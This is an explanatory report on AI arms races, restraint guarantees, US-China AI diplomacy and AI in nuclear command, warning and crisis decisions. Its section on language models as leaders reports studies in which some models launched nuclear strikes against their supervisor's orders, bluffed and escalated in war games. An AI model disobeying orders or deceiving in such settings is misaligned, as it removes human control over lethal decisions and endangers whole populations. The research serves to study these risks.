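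Lowering the value of a mutual race to 1 does not change the best choice. The best choice changes if a mutual race would be worse than defeat, which is possible if the race could end in human extinction. It also changes if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, because the lone racer might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. In that case, two governments that trusted each other would both hold back.

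Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that racing to develop advanced AI could lead to preventive war, AI systems that escape human control, leaders who use AI to seize power, and the gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Solving the technical problem of control would not prevent the other dangers. They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the company from delaying it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before the next ones replace them.

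Supporters of an AI race argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that those systems can help with the research. That is a reasonable argument for continuing to develop AI, but it does not show that developing it quickly is safe. Laws and international agreements also take time, however capable the AI is.

The best reply concerns the case where a rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do in that case, but they argue that nobody can be certain a rival will behave this way, and that a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence.

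### How AI differs from the bomb

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use them to draw lessons for governing AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies will not carry over to AI.

| | Atomic bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a rival to follow | Four years, from 1945 to 1949 | Months for published models so far |
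| Visible signs | Uranium and plutonium plants, nuclear tests | Data centres and chips, but not what a model can do |
| Uses | Mostly a weapon, with reactors as a related technology | Business, science, government and war |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In October 2025, it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months. If AI continues to spread this quickly, a monopoly will be much harder to keep than the atomic monopoly was. Spying has also long helped rivals catch up. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet agents infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security.

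These figures compare models that companies have released, so the lead in unreleased models may be longer. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster and its rival's no faster, the leader would make almost six years of progress at the old pace in seven months. Chips spread more slowly than models do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending American export controls at the time.

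A nuclear test shows both sides that a weapon works, and AI has no equivalent. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days. A breakthrough in AI might be a file on a company's computers, and other governments might hear of it late or doubt it. This uncertainty makes bluffing easier and could lead a government to attack a project that was failing.

AI's many uses make it harder to ban or attack. A state that bombed a data centre might also cut off a hospital or a bank. A state that agreed not to build powerful AI would give up possible medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. But countries can benefit from one another's AI, unlike one another's bombs, which gives a lagging state some reason to tolerate a rival's lead.

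Rivals can misjudge who controls AI when private companies own it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. The American defence department has since given contracts to several leading AI companies. The Chinese government might therefore fear a company's lead as much as a secret weapons programme. It might not be reassured even if the American government truthfully said that it did not control the company.

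### Promises of restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that a state could try to earn that trust. They ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, and find most of the usual methods weak.

Governments often show their intentions by making sacrifices. But an aggressive state on its way to dominance gains even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked early, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to appear peaceful. A public promise puts the state's reputation at risk, but a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. A later president might also be less committed to the promise, especially once that much power was available.

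Patell and Guest think a deposit could work better in principle. The United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than conquest, and economic growth from AI could make even a large deposit trivial. If the economy grew tenfold, a deposit that had been worth 10 per cent of it would be worth only 1 per cent.

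They also suggest smaller steps, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. These would be easier to adopt, but Congress might not punish a president for an attack that seemed to benefit the United States. Some signals could also backfire. For example, a new rule on secret AI weapons might make other governments think the United States had such weapons.

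Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is already unsure whether AI dominance is possible or whether the United States wants it. Such a rival doesn't need complete proof. In the earlier example, lowering the chance that the United States would misuse its power from 50 to 25 per cent would cut the overall danger from 12.5 to about 6 per cent.

### Guarantees built into chips

In *Part III* of a series of reports on AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a way to make promises about AI that do not depend on trust. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden work. The processors could support limits on everyone's AI, to preserve the balance of power, or a promise by the leader in AI not to build certain weapons.

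| Promise | What other states could check | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on computing used for training | The amount of calculation on registered chips | That no large secret stock of chips exists, and that better algorithms do not make up the difference |
| AI that refuses to help attack others | Tests of a known model, and perhaps proof that it has not changed | That the refusals are reliable and no hidden model exists |
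| Weapons that work only in defence | How the AI controlling them is set up | That the software can tell defence from attack |
| A veto over each other's computing | Whether chips stop without a valid licence | That neither side has found a way round the lock |

Aarne and Petrie describe the veto as a less violent version of MAIM. If each side could switch off much of the other's computing, the state that was behind could demand a slowdown without firing a missile. Unlike sabotage, this would require both governments to agree beforehand and install the locks on their own chips.

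Inspectors could detect large-scale cheating more easily than small thefts. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 of them, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A thief might need only one to copy a powerful model from the system. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want governments to watch the factories and track the chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

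A leading state would rather promise not to threaten others than accept a limit on its lead, because the promise would let it keep most of its advantage. A lagging state has good reason to want the lead itself limited. If it accepts a promise that covers only the weapons it can foresee, it may be far behind by the time someone invents a different one, and it will then have much less power to demand a new agreement.

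Whether such an agreement would last depends on how dangerous governments think a race is. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and the first side to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning. These are the limits of the range that Aarne and Petrie consider. Suppose also that both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. A government would then expect to gain from cheating if the race is safe, but not if it has more than an 11 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same treaty was worth keeping simply because one was less worried about AI.

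### The United States and China begin to talk

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which were almost identical except that the Americans called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

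On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained publicly how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the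 Chinese account of the meeting did promise more cooperation on AI.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If a training run failed mysteriously or a data centre caught fire, one government could ask the other about it before assuming sabotage. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, officials still had to settle how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Sharing test methods could also help each side judge how capable the other's models are, though neither has offered to let the other inspect unreleased systems.

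The announcements do not limit how far ahead either country can get in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with that competition. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

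## AI in nuclear forces, warning and crisis decisions

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence well before it gave any state a decisive strategic advantage. A state that could find its rival's hidden missiles, shoot down the ones it missed or cut the rival's commanders off from their forces would have less retaliation to fear. Striking first would then look better even on a weaker suspicion that the rival was about to attack. AI could also make deterrence safer, for example by catching false alarms.

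The danger is still mostly a forecast. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who all have posts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile missiles survive by moving. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last detected it. If satellites pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres, and roads narrow the search further. AI matters because no team of analysts could study that many images in time. But a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and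 redirect the missile in flight, or attack from much closer.

The software also has to tell launchers from ordinary traffic. If a country has 100 launchers among 10,000 similar trucks, a program that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers will produce 195 targets. An attacker with enough warheads could hit them all, but the five launchers the program missed could still destroy several cities.

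Past hunts for mobile missiles have gone badly. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scuds, and the US Air Force's survey of the war found no firm proof that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors are far better now, as Israel's attacks on Iranian launchers in 2025 suggest, but many of those launchers survived. RAND researcher Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side hiding its missiles just as much, by designing decoys and false radio traffic to fool the other side's algorithms.

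Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers mainly listen. A modern missile submarine can be quieter than the waves, shipping and marine life around it. Software can pick a faint, regular sound out of the background noise, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. If each underwater drone could detect submarines up to 10 kilometres away, watching 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 drones, each needing power and a way to report what it detects.

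It would be easier to wait near a port or strait and follow each submarine out. This tactic threatens China more than the United States, because Chinese submarines have to pass through narrow, closely watched waters to reach the open Pacific.

Generous and colleagues include detecting undersea vehicles among the problems that AI might solve cheaply, but their main example is codebreaking. They estimate that six experts might cost a million dollars for each promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. That comparison applies to problems whose answers are quick to check. An agent can test a codebreaking algorithm in minutes, but testing a new submarine sensor requires ships, a submarine and months at sea.

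### Missile defence

AI could help missile defence most by telling warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so speed doesn't distinguish them. If 100 warheads arrive with ten decoys each, the defender faces 1,100 objects. A program that correctly rules out 90 per cent of the decoys leaves 200 objects, which cuts the number of interceptors needed by more than four-fifths.

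The attacker can respond by putting the warheads inside balloons too. Better software cannot distinguish the warheads from the decoys if the sensors record no difference between them.

The defender also needs enough interceptors. In 2025 a study group of the American Physical Society estimated that a defence based in orbit would need about 16,000 interceptors to stop ten North Korean missiles shortly after launch, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. AI might improve the interceptors' design and speed up the decision to fire, but the defender would still have to build and launch them. That would take several years, and Russia or China would see it happening and could add warheads in the meantime.

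### Attacks on command systems

A cyberattack avoids most of these physical obstacles because the attacker tries to block the launch order rather than destroy the missiles. AI agents make it much cheaper to search for software flaws, and the attacker may need only one, while the defender has to find and fix them all.

Governments protect nuclear command systems from hacking by keeping the most important networks separate from the internet. This can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated Iranian computers, probably on memory sticks. Governments can also send orders by more than one route, including cables, satellites, radio and aircraft. Some of the equipment has been too old for modern malware. American missile forces, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. British submarine commanders also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, out of reach of hackers,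 that tells them what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

An attacker would also find it hard to know beforehand whether the attack would work, because a full test on the enemy's real system would reveal the flaw and the enemy would fix it. Advisers could tell a president only that the enemy's missiles would probably not launch.

Governments are making some of these systems less isolated. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, with AI sorting the information. One of the plan's five priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. Extra connections could help leaders keep control of their forces during an attack, but they also give intruders more ways in. Even spying could be dangerous, because a government that found foreign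 code in its command network during a crisis might take it for the start of a first strike.

A disarming attack would have to defeat several protections at once. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of neutralising each of a rival's three forces (silos, mobile missiles and submarines), its chance of neutralising all three would be about 73 per cent. In August 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that even very advanced AI would struggle to defeat all these protections at once.

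### How fast armed forces can change

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that how fast AI advances matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it. They have to fit a new tool into training, doctrine and routine, which takes years.

Generous and colleagues find the same slowness more worrying, because if AI helped a rival find a weakness in its submarines or warheads, the United States might not be able to fix it in time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead take about ten years. They suggest preparing several different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but they concede that this could start an arms race.

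Slow procurement protects deterrence best against methods that need a lot of new hardware, such as drone fleets and interceptors. It protects much less against cyberattack, because an attacker could exploit a software flaw as soon as it found one. AI could therefore upset the nuclear balance fastest through cyberattack, although the attacker would be less certain of the result than with the other methods.

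### Early warning and time to decide

The strongest argument for AI in nuclear forces is that it could prevent mistakes like the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A program trained on years of satellite data might have recognised that the apparent missile launches were sunlight reflected off high clouds. It could also compare satellite, radar and intelligence reports within seconds, which would give leaders more time to decide in the half hour before missiles arrived.

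Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulations. In November 1979, a simulated attack got into the live computers of the American warning centre, and operators saw what looked like a full Soviet strike. They checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. An AI system that received the same false data might well have classified it as a real attack, because the simulation was designed to look like one.

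The American rule is to look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a single program interprets both sets of data and makes an error of its own on one day in 10,000, false alarms that both sensors seem to confirm would come about every 27 years. AI is safer as an additional check, alongside people who can see the original data, than as the only link between the sensors and the commander.

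Leaders may also not get to use the time that AI saves. If AI lets a government assess an attack in one minute instead of five, the government could give its president four more minutes to think, or it could plan to launch four minutes sooner.

The Soviet Perimeter system shows that automation can make it easier for leaders to wait before launching. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, entered service in the 1980s and was designed to allow retaliation even if an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. If leaders had activated it in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation. Leaders who trusted the system had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, but they also had to trust that it would never mistake an earthquake or a communications failure for a war.

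### Language models as leaders

AI could also influence nuclear decisions by giving advice. Since 2024 researchers have tested this by asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as leaders or advisers in invented crises.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first large experiments on language models in crisis decisions. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each model ten times in each scenario. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

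That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers changed with details of the scenario.

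In 2025, Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 newer models had more freedom to act. Fujimoto and Benz report that some of the models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

### *AI Arms and Influence*

The study that attracted most attention was *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London. Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. They announced what they meant to do, then chose an action ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

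At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. The models bluffed, and they adjusted their play to a rival's past bluffs and to their predictions of its next move. Threats led to escalation more often than to concessions. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence under pressure, but none ever gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

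The result comes from only 21 games between three models, which is a small sample. Payne's rules also sometimes raised an action above the level a model had chosen, to imitate accidents. Deadlines and a contest for territory may have made the models treat the crisis as a game to win.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test with simpler questions. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis. The others covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop another country from building them. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger it faced. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

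In the escalation scenarios, a model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that were nuclear threats or attacks ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order.

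| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer five times | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

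The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This may be prejudice from the training data, but it may also reflect real policy, since Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use. Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other models.

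A model that is restrained in a crisis may not favour arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Part of this result comes from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

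### What the games say about real decisions

Payne found nuclear use in almost every game, while Jensen and colleagues found it in fewer than one answer in fifty. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, a game with 30 decisions would include at least one nuclear attack about 45 per cent of the time. The rest of the gap probably arises because each model in Payne's games had to respond to an opponent that was also escalating. A model that answers single questions sensibly may therefore still behave badly in a long crisis.

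None of these experiments shows that a government with AI advisers would start a nuclear war. No government has said that it would let a language model make that decision, and real leaders have allies, generals and their own lives to think about. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and they stress that their results apply only to the versions they tested. Touchent, whom they cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, which makes it hard to say that a model's recommendations on nuclear war are stable.

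The instability is a practical problem for any staff that uses these systems. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a certain crisis. If five officers consult it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation, perhaps without knowing that colleagues got a different one. Officers who already favour a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended it.

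AI could still help a leader in a crisis by listing options that tired advisers had missed or by arguing the opponent's side. These uses don't require the model to recommend anything, and they leave more of the judgement to people who can question the model's output.

### Checking agreements

AI could also help keep the peace by making arms treaties easier to verify. In 2021 independent researchers found China's new missile silos by studying commercial satellite images. Inspectors could use AI to run such searches routinely and decide where to look, which would make it harder to cheat on a treaty. But software that can count a country's mobile launchers can also help an attacker find them, so a state that depends on hiding its missiles has reason to resist its use even for inspections.

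Limits on AI itself are much harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and a command centre's owner could install different software the day after an inspection.

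### Agreements on human control

The United States and China made their first joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point. The two countries did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections.

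According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control nuclear use. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Perry World House notes that governments have found it easy to reject the idea of an algorithm launching missiles, but have not yet made formal commitments against it. These promises also leave out most of the uses of AI that matter. A state could keep its promise of human control even if software detected an attack, assessed it and planned the response, leaving the president three minutes to approve the strike.

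In November 2026 it looked as if Russia might join. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating limits on AI in the nuclear sphere, for a possible meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen. According to Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, Russia was the most cautious of the three because formal restrictions on its command systems could limit its freedom of action.

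Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November, but their declaration doesn't mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The American and Russian governments published similar versions, as Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The dialogue has no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

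One useful result of the meeting may be that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition for negotiating, which is that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China and the United States had last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

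Other countries have tried to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. According to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, none of the nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, and they objected that its vague wording could restrict military development.

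Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about most other arms control, partly because private companies developed the AI. The companies' standards and testing methods are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

Some of the most practical steps need no AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and with China, but the United States and China have none with each other, although China gave notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. The paper also suggests that China set up a centre, staffed day and night, to receive these notices. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research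 rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.
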